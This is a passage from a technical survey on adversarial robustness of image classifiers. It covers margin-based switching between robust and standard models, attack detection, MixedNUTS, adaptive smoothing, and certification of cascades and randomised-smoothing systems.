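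Margin consistency is useful for choosing between two models, but it isn't enough. We can use it to judge how easily an attacker could change an answer, but not whether the answer is right, which is what the choice depends on. A misclassified clean picture can have a large margin and be far from the decision boundary.

The tests also provide little evidence about pictures that have already been attacked. Ngnawé and colleagues checked the adversarial examples that FAB produced. In a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, 99% of these had logit margins of at most 0.06, far below the detection threshold of 11.04. But FAB searches for the smallest successful change, so its examples lie almost on the boundary by design. An attacker who used the whole radius could move further past the boundary and produce larger margins. Ngnawé and colleagues leave adaptive attacks of this kind to future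 work.

### Declining to answer

A system can refuse to answer when the robust model's margin is small, instead of handing over to a standard model. An attacker who lowers the margin then causes a refusal rather than a wrong answer. That could still be a serious problem if refusals are expensive, for example because a person has to check each refused picture.

Refusal also changes which margins matter. A standard model used as the second option usually misclassifies the attacked pictures that the robust model gets wrong. A system that can refuse instead can avoid those mistakes, but only if the robust model's margins on them are small. The margin therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones among attacked pictures too.

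Earlier work tried to train this behaviour into the model. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020), Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a network to spread its probability more evenly as the perturbation grew, so that a confidence threshold would reject attacked pictures. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022), Pang, Zhang and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a second output that estimates the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the model gives its answer a probability above 1/2, the answer is right exactly when the correct class also has a probability above 1/2. A perfect second output would therefore catch every mistake made with confidence above 1/2, though a real one makes errors.

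#### Refusing with a Lipschitz limit

When L is known, the inequality from Zhang and colleagues gives a rule for detecting attacks. Since m(x) can't be negative, every successful attack within the radius produces a margin of at most √2·L·ε. A system that refuses every picture with a margin at or below this value will catch all of these attacks, whatever method the attacker used, but it will also refuse every clean picture with a margin that small. On SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1, their method caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10 and refused fewer clean pictures than the other certified detectors they tested.

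For ordinary pretrained networks, where no useful limit on L is available, they estimate it separately for each picture. Their basic detector takes the incoming picture z and runs its own PGD attack on it within the radius ε, which gives a second picture z′. Writing m for the signed margin of the class predicted at z, it then calculates

L′ = (m(z) − m(z′)) / (√2·ε)

and refuses to answer if

m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε

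Substituting the first formula into the second turns the right-hand side into m(z) − m(z′), so the condition simplifies to m(z′) ≤ 0, which doesn't involve the Lipschitz constant. The detector therefore attacks each incoming picture and refuses to answer if the attack can change the prediction or produce a tie.

This test is sensible because, if z is an adversarial example, the original picture lies within the radius and has a different prediction, so a perfect search would always find a change. But the test also rejects every clean picture that it can attack successfully, which may be nearly all of them for a standard network. The refined detector adds a nearby picture with a higher margin to the calculation, and for the same z′ it rejects at least as many pictures.

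For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the refined detector rejected 93.6% of clean images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. When the VGG16 was adversarially trained, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of successful attacks. Detection by margin therefore depends on robust training, much as selection by margin does.

The results look much better at smaller radii. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a radius of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues caught every successful attack and refused only 3.6% of clean pictures. The best earlier detector they tested caught 89.5% and refused 11.2%. But a radius of 0.1 is tiny. If the picture has 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can change about 650 of its 150,528 colour values by one step each, out of 255.

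With an estimated L′, the guarantee covers only some attacks. On a standard CIFAR-10 VGG16, the detectors caught every successful attack in the tests, but only 62% to 82% of these attacks met the conditions for a formal certificate. Checking the conditions requires the original clean image, which a deployed system doesn't have, so it can't check which of its refusals the certificate covers.

#### Evidential adversarial training

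In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) propose that a robust model can also learn to give better confidence scores. Their network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives values α₁ to α_K, and dividing these by their sum gives the class probabilities. With evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the values are 9, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. With no evidence for any class, every class gets the same probability.

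During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the α values, and the loss penalises that change. The system gives no answer when the entropy of the class probabilities is too high. Sournac and colleagues did not test the margin, which can rank pictures differently than entropy does.

They compared their method with six others on CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all pictures that a model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible share of pictures it might answer, so lower is better. Averaged over clean pictures and AutoAttack, their method had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the strongest existing method, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. Both methods use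 weight perturbation, which also exposes the network to small worst-case changes in its weights during training. In a test with one kind of augmentation, removing it from their method raised the AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, worse than the 7.93 for ordinary adversarial training.

AUGRC combines how often a model is wrong with how well it ranks its answers. If e is the error rate and A is the probability that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, then

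AUGRC = e²/2 + (1 − A)·e·(1 − e)

We can use this to work out A from the published figures. These are the results under AutoAttack with basic augmentation:

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 0.98 |
| IKL-AT, a recent variant | 56.18% | 11.27 | 0.93 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.38% | 10.70 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT has a better AUGRC than ordinary adversarial training only because it makes fewer mistakes. Its ranking is worse, which supports Sournac and colleagues' warning that more robust models can have less reliable confidence scores. Evidential training avoids most of this loss in ranking quality, but here it doesn't rank answers better than ordinary adversarial training.

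These values of A may be too high. If the benchmark used the unaltered picture wherever AutoAttack failed and returned no perturbation, the confidence of the right answers "under attack" was measured on clean pictures.

Even with a high A, a system may be able to answer few pictures safely. With a different augmentation, IKL-AT had an accuracy of 55.38% under AutoAttack, and A works out at 0.91. If the system could tolerate errors in 5% of its answers, a perfect ranking would let it answer 58% of the attacked pictures. In practice it could answer only 23%, because too many of its wrong answers were among its most confident.

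## Reshaping the robust model's margins to improve the choice

The threshold and mixing rules could correct more of the robust model's mistakes on clean inputs if its margins on those mistakes were further below its margins on correct answers under attack. MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) is designed to widen this gap without retraining either network. It transforms the robust model's logits with a formula that has three adjustable parameters, reduces the standard model's output to its predicted class, and mixes the two with a constant weight α.

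### The transformation

The formula first standardises the robust model's logits for each picture. If u is a standardised logit, the reshaped logit is

s · sign(v) · |v|^p, with v = GELU(u + c)

Adding the negative number c lowers every logit. GELU, a smooth clamping function, multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable is below it. This leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pulls negative ones close to zero. Raising the result to a power p greater than 1 shrinks values below 1 and enlarges values above 1, and s sets the overall scale.

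For CIFAR-10, the published settings are s = 5, c = −1.1 and p = 4. The table shows their effect on two made-up pictures with ten classes. In the first, one class has a much higher logit than the rest, with logits of 8, 2, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −3. In the second, five classes have similar high logits, with logits of 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2 and −3. Each pair of numbers is for the two classes that had the highest logits at the start.

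| Step | Clear winner | Five classes competing |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 8, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Standardise | 2.70, 0.67 | 1.34, 0.89 |
| Add c = −1.1 | 1.60, −0.43 | 0.24, −0.21 |
| Clamp with GELU | 1.51, −0.14 | 0.14, −0.09 |
| Raise to the power 4, keeping the sign | 5.18, −0.0004 | 0.0004, −0.0001 |
| Multiply by s = 5 | 25.9, −0.002 | 0.002, −0.0003 |
| Probability margin, original logits | 0.99 | 0.25 |
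| Probability margin, standardised logits | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Probability margin, reshaped logits | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

The CIFAR-10 system always keeps the robust model's answer if that model's margin is at least about 0.001. The margin for the first picture is far above this. The margin for the second is below it, so if the standard model predicts another class, the system uses that class.

Bai and colleagues describe the transformation as reducing the robust model's authority when classes compete. At these settings, whether it does so depends on how many classes are competing. Suppose only two classes are close, with logits of 6, 5, 0, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2, −2 and −2. The margin is 0.46 with the original logits, 0.13 after standardising and 0.58 after reshaping, so the transformation makes the robust model more confident. The reshaped margin depends most on how far the top logit is above the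 average for all ten classes. If the distance is less than about 1.4 standard deviations, the margin falls below 0.001. When two classes are well clear of the rest, the margin falls that low only if they are almost exactly tied.

GELU also has a small dip below zero, which can change the order of the low-scoring classes. If the top standardised logit is below 1.1, the robust model's predicted class can change too. This does little harm, because all the reshaped logits are so close to zero that the standard model determines the answer. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the transformation lowered the robust model's own clean accuracy from 93.27% to 93.25%. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not change.

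### Choosing the settings

The developer has to choose s, p, c and α together. Bai and colleagues want as few clean mistakes as possible to have margins at or above the mixing rule's threshold, (1 − α)/α, because those are the mistakes that the standard model can't correct. At the same time, at least a share β of the robust model's right answers under attack must stay at or above the threshold. In symbols, they

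minimise P[m(X) ≥ (1 − α)/α]

subject to P[m*(Z) ≥ (1 − α)/α] ≥ β

where X is a clean picture that the robust model gets wrong, Z is a picture that it still gets right under attack, m is the margin after reshaping, and m* is the lowest such margin within the attack radius. They set β to 98.5% for the two CIFAR sets and 99.0% for ImageNet.

Neither line mentions the standard model, so a developer could replace that model later and keep the same settings. The search itself is simple:

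1. Run the robust model on clean pictures and save the standardised logits for its mistakes.
2. Attack the robust model once with minimum-margin AutoAttack, and save the standardised logits for the pictures it still gets right.
3. Try eight values each of s, p and c, or 512 combinations. For each one, reshape the saved logits and find q, the margin that a share 1 − β of the attacked right answers fall below.
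4. Calculate the share of clean mistakes with margins of at least q.
5. Keep the combination with the lowest share, and set α = 1/(1 + q).

The last formula comes from setting (1 − α)/α equal to q. There is no reason to use a lower threshold than q, because that would only leave more clean mistakes uncorrected. Apart from the attack, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. It produced these settings:

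| Test set | s | c | p | α | Threshold (1 − α)/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.0142 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.0030 |

Because α is rounded, a value of 0.999 could stand for anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, so the CIFAR-10 threshold could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, a threefold range. The other three CIFAR-10 settings are also at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have found a better combination, though Bai and colleagues warn that very large powers can cause numerical problems.

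The paper's list of base networks has its column headings swapped, so the standard networks appear as robust and the robust ones as standard. The code that Bai and colleagues released has the correct labels, with ResNet-152 as the standard model for both CIFAR datasets.

The threshold depends on very few pictures. On CIFAR-100, the search used 1,000 pictures, and the robust model gets about 430 of 1,000 right under attack. Since 1.5% of 430 is between six and seven, the six or seven lowest margins determine q. With 300 pictures, q would depend on the lowest two, and with 100, on little more than the single lowest. This probably explains the results Bai and colleagues got with fewer pictures. With 300, clean accuracy was 83.0% and robust accuracy 41.5%, almost the same as the 82.8% and 41.6% for 1,000. With 100, clean accuracy rose to 85.1% and robust accuracy fell to 39.5%, as we would expect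 if the threshold was too high.

Overfitting in the usual sense does not seem to be a problem. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 41.60% on the 1,000 pictures used in the search and 41.82% on the other 9,000. On ImageNet, it was 60.80% on the pictures used and 57.93% on the rest, but a difference of that size between samples could easily be due to chance.

### Results

The robust accuracy figures below come from attacks that Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixed system. The last column shows what share of the clean-accuracy gap between the robust and standard models MixedNUTS closed.

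| Test set | Robust model, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust | Change in points | Clean gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | +1.92 / −1.36 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | +7.86 / −0.87 | 49% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | +2.56 / −1.06 | 35% |

MixedNUTS makes the best trade on CIFAR-100, where it gains about nine points of clean accuracy for every point of robust accuracy it loses, compared with 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet. This is partly because the robust model makes far more mistakes on clean images in CIFAR-100, which leaves more to correct.

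Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-100, the standard ResNet gets more answers right overall than MixedNUTS only if attackers alter fewer than about 17% of inputs. It gets more right than the robust WideResNet alone only if they alter fewer than about 27%. The robust model alone is the best choice only when attackers alter more than about 90% of inputs. A developer who expects almost no attacks, and does not mind failing on the few that occur, has no reason to use MixedNUTS.

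Most of the gain comes from the reshaping. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture of the same two networks without a nonlinear transformation had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% robust accuracy. Adding GELU alone, without tuning s, p and c, gave 77.9% and 40.4%. The full method gave 82.8% and 41.6%.

Bai and colleagues also compared MixedNUTS with TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They combined two networks from the TRADES family, one trained for accuracy and one for robustness, and got a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than single networks trained at intermediate settings. To check whether the gain came only from the combination's larger size, they trained a single TRADES network of the same total size, and it did no better than the original. But they kept the original training schedule, which they suspect does not suit the larger network, so a well-trained larger network might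 still match the combination.

MixedNUTS is easier to adjust than a single network. A developer who wants more clean accuracy can lower β and repeat only the quick part of the search, using the saved logits from the original attack. Changing the balance in a single network usually means retraining it, and the result can be hard to predict. In one experiment, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) doubled the weight on clean images when training CIFAR-10 networks for several attack radii at once. For a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, while accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and accuracy at 8/255 also rose, from 43.45% to 44.85%.

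The extra computation comes mainly from running a second network. Bai and colleagues report an increase over a robust model of "as low as 24.79%", but that figure is for CIFAR-10, where the robust network itself needs an unusually large amount of computation. Their operation counts imply increases of 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet.

On RobustBench, MixedNUTS ranks third for robustness on CIFAR-100, 0.86 points behind the leader. The two entries above it have clean accuracies of only about 75%, and the next single network below it has a robust accuracy of 39.18%. On CIFAR-10, it ranks sixth. It was third when Bai and colleagues wrote the paper, but larger robust networks have since overtaken it.

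The fall in rank is weak evidence about the method, since a developer can replace the robust network. If MixedNUTS used the current CIFAR-10 leader, closed the same share of the gap in clean accuracy and kept the same share of the leader's robustness, the combination would reach about 95.5% clean accuracy and 72.3% robust accuracy. This is only our estimate, and it may not hold because a network can be more robust without having more useful margins.

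### Which parts of the method matter

The power seems to account for most of the separation between the two groups of margins. Bai and colleagues repeated the search with GELU, with ReLU (which sets negative numbers to exactly zero), and with no clamp at all. For the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, the share of clean mistakes at or above the threshold was 50.0% with either clamp and 50.4% without one. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it was 67.1% in all three cases. The clamp is still useful because it avoids extreme powers. Without it, the best power was 10.5 for the WideResNet and 9.14 for the ResNet-18, compared with 3.57 and 4.00 with GELU.

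The 67.1% also shows how much depends on the robust model, since even the best settings in the search gave the standard model a chance to correct only about a third of that ResNet-18's mistakes on clean inputs.

The evidence for reducing the standard model's output to a single class is thin, a gain of three pictures in 1,000 under attack. Even if exactly three pictures changed and all of them improved, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, a quarter of the time. A better reason for the one-hot output is that it simplifies the mathematics. The mixture's answer then depends only on the standard model's predicted class and the robust model's probabilities, which makes the quick search possible.

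Bai and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't calculate gradients for one robust model could use the settings found for a similar one. They report that the best values for three CIFAR-10 models were almost the same, with s = 5.0 and c = −1.1 for all three and p = 4.0, 4.0 and 2.71. But 5.0 and −1.1 are the limits of the search range, so the best values for all three models might lie outside it and be quite different from each other. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although settings taken from a similar model may still work well.

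### Whether the system keeps the robustness it aims for

In theory, the mixed system should keep at least a share β of the robust model's robust accuracy, because the search requires that share of its right answers under attack to meet the condition for the mixing rule's guarantee. The measured shares are slightly lower on all three test sets:

| Test set | Target β | Share of robust accuracy kept | Shortfall in test pictures |
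|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 29 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 23 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 99.0% | 98.2% | 23 of 5,000 |

These figures don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the developer knows the true minimum margins for the whole population of pictures. The search uses estimates from 1,000 pictures. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is set using only about 430 correct answers under attack, so sampling error alone could easily move the share kept 0.6 percentage points from the target. That could explain the shortfall there and most likely the one on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet shortfall is about twice its expected sampling error.

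We should also expect a systematic shortfall because the search reuses perturbations from before the reshaping. When Bai and colleagues attacked the reshaped CIFAR-100 model directly, 66.7% of clean mistakes, rather than 50.0%, had margins at or above the threshold needed for the 98.5% target.

The standard model could then correct at most a third of the robust model's clean mistakes instead of half. If it is equally accurate on mistakes with large and small margins, the possible gain in clean accuracy falls from about 8.1 points to 5.4. Searching again for s, p and c with the new perturbations might recover some of the loss. Bai and colleagues conclude that their algorithm still works well enough as an approximation, and the measured accuracies support this conclusion. But roughly a third of the clean gain depends on a threshold that is too high to meet the margin target under the stronger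 attack.

Robust accuracy fell much less, because a low margin only makes an error possible. For an error to occur, the same perturbation must also make the standard model predict a wrong class that the robust model scores close enough to its own choice. The attacks on the complete system did this on few additional pictures. Developers who are satisfied with measured robustness can therefore keep the published settings, but those who want the margin guarantee to cover 98.5% of the robust model's right answers should use a lower threshold.

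### The independence assumption

The search gives equal value to every mistake that the robust model makes on a clean picture with a margin below the threshold, although the standard model will get some of those pictures wrong too. Bai and colleagues justify this by assuming that, among all the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures, the robust model's margin is independent of whether the standard model is right.

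Some pictures are hard for any classifier, such as those where the object is small, partly hidden or easily confused with another class. On these, the robust model's margin is likely to be small and the standard model is more likely to be wrong. The system would then pass the standard model the mistakes that model is least able to correct, and the search would overestimate the gain.

On CIFAR-100, the effect seems small. Under independence, the clean gain would be about 8.1 points, and the measured gain was 7.86. The system therefore corrected 63% of the mistakes below the threshold, compared with a predicted 65%.

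The small difference is in the direction we would expect if both models found the same pictures hard. It could also arise because the proof of Theorem 4.4 overlooks cases where the mixture keeps a low-margin answer because the standard model's class is not the robust model's runner-up. Reshaping makes such cases rarer. It gives nearly all the low-scoring classes the same probability, so the gap to the runner-up is usually close to the gap to any other class, except when two wrong classes are almost tied well above the rest. Together, the two problems seem to reduce the predicted gain on CIFAR-100 by only about 0.2 points, but Bai and colleagues do not give enough detail to repeat the calculation for the other test sets.

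If the assumption fails badly for some pair of models, Bai and colleagues recommend counting only the robust model's mistakes on clean inputs that the standard model classifies correctly. A developer could avoid the assumption altogether by running the mixture at all 512 settings and picking the one with the highest clean accuracy, which takes very little computation once both models' clean logits are saved. The settings would then be specific to that standard model, so replacing it would mean repeating the search, but not the computationally intensive attack.

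### Adaptive smoothing

MixedNUTS uses the same α for every picture. Adaptive smoothing, the earlier method from Bai and colleagues, uses a mixing network that sets α separately for each picture. The network is based on a ResNet-18, takes internal features from two layers of each classifier, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Both classifiers stay fixed while the network trains.

The best weight varies between pictures. The standard model is usually the better choice on clean pictures, and the robust model usually is when an attack targets the standard model. But when Bai and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 mixture that gave the robust model more than 99.67% of the weight, the standard model was more accurate than the robust one on the resulting pictures, because the attack had concentrated on weaknesses of the robust model that the standard model did not share.

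They prove that some function α(x) makes the mixture right whenever either model is right, as long as no point lies within the attack radius of two pictures with different labels. The proof sets α to 0 where the standard model is correct and to 1 elsewhere. This requires knowing the correct labels, so the proof shows that a perfect mixing network is possible in principle, but not whether training can find one.

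The mixing network is hard to train because the robust model rarely fails on training pictures, which leaves few examples for learning when the standard model would be better. A robust ResNet-18 classified 93.01% of its training pictures correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 45.55% of test pictures. Bai and colleagues added a second loss term based directly on which classifier the network should favour for each picture. They also trained the network on attacks with random radii and numbers of steps, including some designed to lower α.

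Even so, the mixing network was much better against the kinds of attack it had seen in training. The following CIFAR-100 results use an older robust WideResNet, which on its own has 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack:

| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradients | 83.99% | 23.54% |
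| PGD with the mixing network's gradients | 83.96% | 26.37% |
| The two APGD attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 32.94% |

The network trained on attacks that did not use its own gradients did well against the same kind of PGD, with an accuracy of 40.04%, but lost more than 16 points under AutoAttack. The version trained on APGD might also lose accuracy under a new attack. MixedNUTS has no trained component that could overfit to particular attacks, although its threshold still depends on the attack used to estimate the margins.

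With the stronger WideResNet that MixedNUTS also uses, adaptive smoothing has 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS is 2.13 points lower on clean accuracy and 3.08 points higher on robust accuracy. This doesn't show which method is better, because a developer could also adjust MixedNUTS to favour clean accuracy. The search with only 100 pictures happened to produce such a setting, which reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 39.5% robust accuracy on 1,000 test pictures. Its clean accuracy almost matches adaptive smoothing's, and its slightly higher robust accuracy is within the error for a sample of that size. MixedNUTS appears to do at least as well without a mixing network to train or attack, and it needs about 8% less computation per picture.

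The two methods are compatible, and Bai and colleagues expect that combining them would work better than either alone. They also propose training robust models for better margins as well as higher robust accuracy, since a selection rule can use both. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a similar benefit for detecting attacks. Training methods that enlarge a classifier's margins, including training on pictures with added random noise, made the detector more accurate without changing the detector. Those experiments did not involve choosing between two models, where larger margins help only if they grow more on correct answers under attack than on mistakes on clean pictures.

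## What can be guaranteed about the selected prediction

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes a prediction. Certificates for two models don't automatically give one for the system that chooses between them, because an attacker may be able to change the choice without changing either model's answer. If both models have certificates and predict the same class, it doesn't matter which one the system uses. Otherwise, we also have to prove something about the choice.

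### Three zones under the threshold rule

The simplest proof bounds how fast the robust model's margin can change. Suppose a perturbation of size ε can change any class's signed margin by at most Lε. This L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself, so it already includes the constant c from the earlier distance formula. The top-two margin is the largest of the signed margins, so it also changes by at most Lε.

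The threshold rule uses the robust model's answer when its margin is at least τ. For a picture with margin m:

- If m is at least τ + Lε, the margin stays at or above τ everywhere within the radius, and the system always uses the robust model.
- If m is below τ − Lε, the margin stays below τ, and the system always hands over to the standard model.
- In between, an attacker may be able to influence the choice.

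With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the margin can change by at most 0.2:

| Robust model's margin | Model used within the radius | What a guarantee still requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Always the robust model | Nothing |
| From 0.1 up to 0.5 | May depend on the attacker | A certificate for the standard model, and agreement between the models |
| Below 0.1 | Always the standard model | A certificate for the standard model |

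A margin of 0.5 or more guarantees the predicted class as well as the choice of classifier. The signed margin of the predicted class can't fall below 0.3, so no other class can overtake it.

In the middle zone, both models generally need certificates and have to agree. In this example, the robust model doesn't need a certificate, because the system would use a changed answer from it only if an attacker turned its lead for one class into a lead of at least 0.3 for another, and the margins can move by only 0.2. Whenever τ is greater than Lε, only the standard model can change the system's prediction.

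Below 0.1, the choice between the classifiers is fixed, but this does little to guarantee the selected prediction because an attacker can attack only the standard model, which usually has no certificate.

If we can prove nothing about the standard model, the system has a guarantee only for pictures with margins of at least 0.5, while the robust model alone has one for every margin above 0.2. The system's guaranteed radius is (m − τ)/L, compared with m/L for the robust model alone. For a picture with a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.15 instead of 0.30. Raising τ to correct more clean mistakes therefore shrinks the guaranteed radius of every picture.

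This analysis needs a proven Lipschitz constant L for the robust model, but not for the standard model, so the developer would have to use a robust network designed to have a small L. An L estimated by attacking the network gives only an estimate of the zones.

### Comparing two margins that can both move

Under the max-margin rule, an attacker can lower one model's margin and raise the other's at the same time, changing the difference between them by up to (L₁ + L₂)ε. If the margins differ by more than that, the attacker cannot change which model is selected. The selected model's prediction cannot change either, because its margin is too large for the attacker to erase.

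If ε is 0.1 and both models have L = 2, the margins must differ by more than 0.4. If the standard model instead has L = 50, they must differ by more than 5.2, which is impossible for probability margins. The standard model's L would have to be below 8 for any picture to qualify. When the margins are too close, the only simple guarantee is again for pictures where both models have certificates and agree.

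### Why cascades of certified models are unsound

A cascade runs several models in a fixed order and returns the first answer that has a certificate at radius ε, or the last model's answer if none has one. Earlier researchers treated the cascade's answer as certified whenever any model in it had a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that this is wrong, even if every individual certificate is valid.

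Their counterexample needs only two models and two nearby inputs. We can put the inputs on a line at 0 and 0.8, with an attack radius of 1. The first model predicts dog for everything to the right of −0.5, and the second predicts cat for everything to the left of 1.5.

| | Input at 0 | Input at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Dog | Dog |
| Distance to its boundary | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Certificate at radius 1? | No | Yes |
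| Second model | Cat | Cat |
| Distance to its boundary | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Certificate at radius 1? | Yes | No |
| Cascade | Cat, "certified" | Dog, "certified" |

Each model gives the same answer on both inputs. The attacker changes only which model has a certificate, and this makes the cascade switch from one supposedly certified answer to another.

The three zones explain what went wrong with the cascade of two models. A cascade is a threshold rule that uses the first model's distance to its boundary instead of its margin. That distance can't change by more than the size of the perturbation, so L is 1, and the threshold is ε. The cascade is sure to keep using the first model only if the distance is at least 2ε, and it is never sure to switch to the second, because that would require a distance below zero. Every input less than 2ε from the first model's boundary is therefore in the middle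 zone, where a guarantee requires the models to agree.

### The cascade attack

Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. For a picture that the cascade assigns to class y, the attacker first lists as targets the models that predict something else, since a model that predicts y can't have a valid certificate for another class anywhere within the radius. For each target, the attacker looks for a perturbation that gives the target a certificate and removes the certificates of all earlier models. The last model is always on the list, because the cascade uses its answer without a certificate if no earlier model has one.

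Calculating certificates at every step is slow, so the attack uses a shortcut based on margins. It raises the target's score for its own class and pushes the earlier models towards equal probabilities for all classes. On one cascade of seven networks, the shortcut took 0.06 minutes per batch of 32 pictures instead of 4.34. The attack was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 7.67% compared with 4.93% with real certificates.

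Mangal and colleagues tested cascades from an earlier project on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These are some of the ℓ∞ results:

| Test set and radius | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | "Certified" pictures successfully attacked | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
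| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |

The first row shows the paper's main result, although the abstract gives the claimed accuracy as 97%. The certificates fail much less often on CIFAR-10, but they are not proofs if they fail for even one image in ten.

Mangal and colleagues found that a cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network in 7 of 15 cases, all on MNIST. It was higher in the other eight, including all seven on CIFAR-10. Their abstract and introduction make the cascades look worse by saying that their accuracy under attack is almost always lower. The results don't show that those eight cascades are more robust than the single networks, because a stronger attack could lower a cascade's accuracy but not a single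 network's certified accuracy.

### Voting instead of choosing

As a sound alternative, Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting. Each model has a fixed weight, and the system predicts the class with the most weight behind it. The answer gets a certificate if

certified weight for the winner > all uncertified weight + certified weight for any other class

Only models without certificates can change their answers within the radius. In the worst case, they all switch to the strongest rival, but the condition ensures that the winner still has more weight.

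Voting can improve on the individual models. Suppose three equally weighted models each have certified, correct answers on 50 of 100 pictures, and exactly two of them succeed on each of the first 75. The voting system then has certified, correct answers on all 75. The successes of real models rarely overlap so neatly, and Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy on realistic data.

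With only two models, voting can't help. If their weights are equal, both need certificates and have to agree. If one has more weight, it always wins the vote, so the system is just that model. A developer with one standard and one robust model therefore needs a way to certify the choice between them.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for large networks without a Lipschitz constant. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

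σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The true value of p is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the Max-Margin Ensemble, use 100,000 noisy copies per picture for a confidence of 99.9%.

With two models, a developer can smooth before or after choosing. Smoothing each model first and then using the one with the larger vote share gives a weak guarantee. Suppose one model is right with a certified radius of 1.0 and the other is wrong with a radius of 0.6. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.2 can lower the first radius to 0.8 and raise the second to 0.8, which is enough to tie them. Yang and colleagues prove the general result:

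certified radius = (largest radius + smallest radius)/2

A wrong model's radius counts as negative, so the system's radius here is (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. If both models are right, with radii of 1.0 and 0.4, the system's radius is 0.7, still less than the better model's. This is the same condition as for the max-margin rule, with radii in place of margins and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each model.

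The alternative is to run the complete selection rule on every noisy copy and count the system's final answers. The certificate then covers the whole system, however the rule works. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches for pictures on which both smoothed models are right. Choosing first is usually better if the max-margin rule picks the right answer in more than about two thirds of the noisy copies where only one model is right. If it does so in at most half of them, smoothing first is at least as good.

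Smoothing the whole system requires the standard model to classify noisy pictures too, which can greatly reduce the clean accuracy it was included for.

### ACES certifies the choice

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, avoid this problem by smoothing only the robust model and the selection step. Their system, ACES, measures the entropy of the robust network's output on each noisy copy. If the entropy is at most θ, that copy counts as a vote for using the robust network. Otherwise, it counts as a vote for the standard one. The certification procedure is then:

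1. If the vote certifiably favours the robust network, return its smoothed answer. The certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the vote and one for the answer.
2. If the vote certifiably favours the standard network, return that network's answer on the original picture, with no certificate.
3. If the vote is too close to certify, return the class that both networks predict, or no answer if they disagree.

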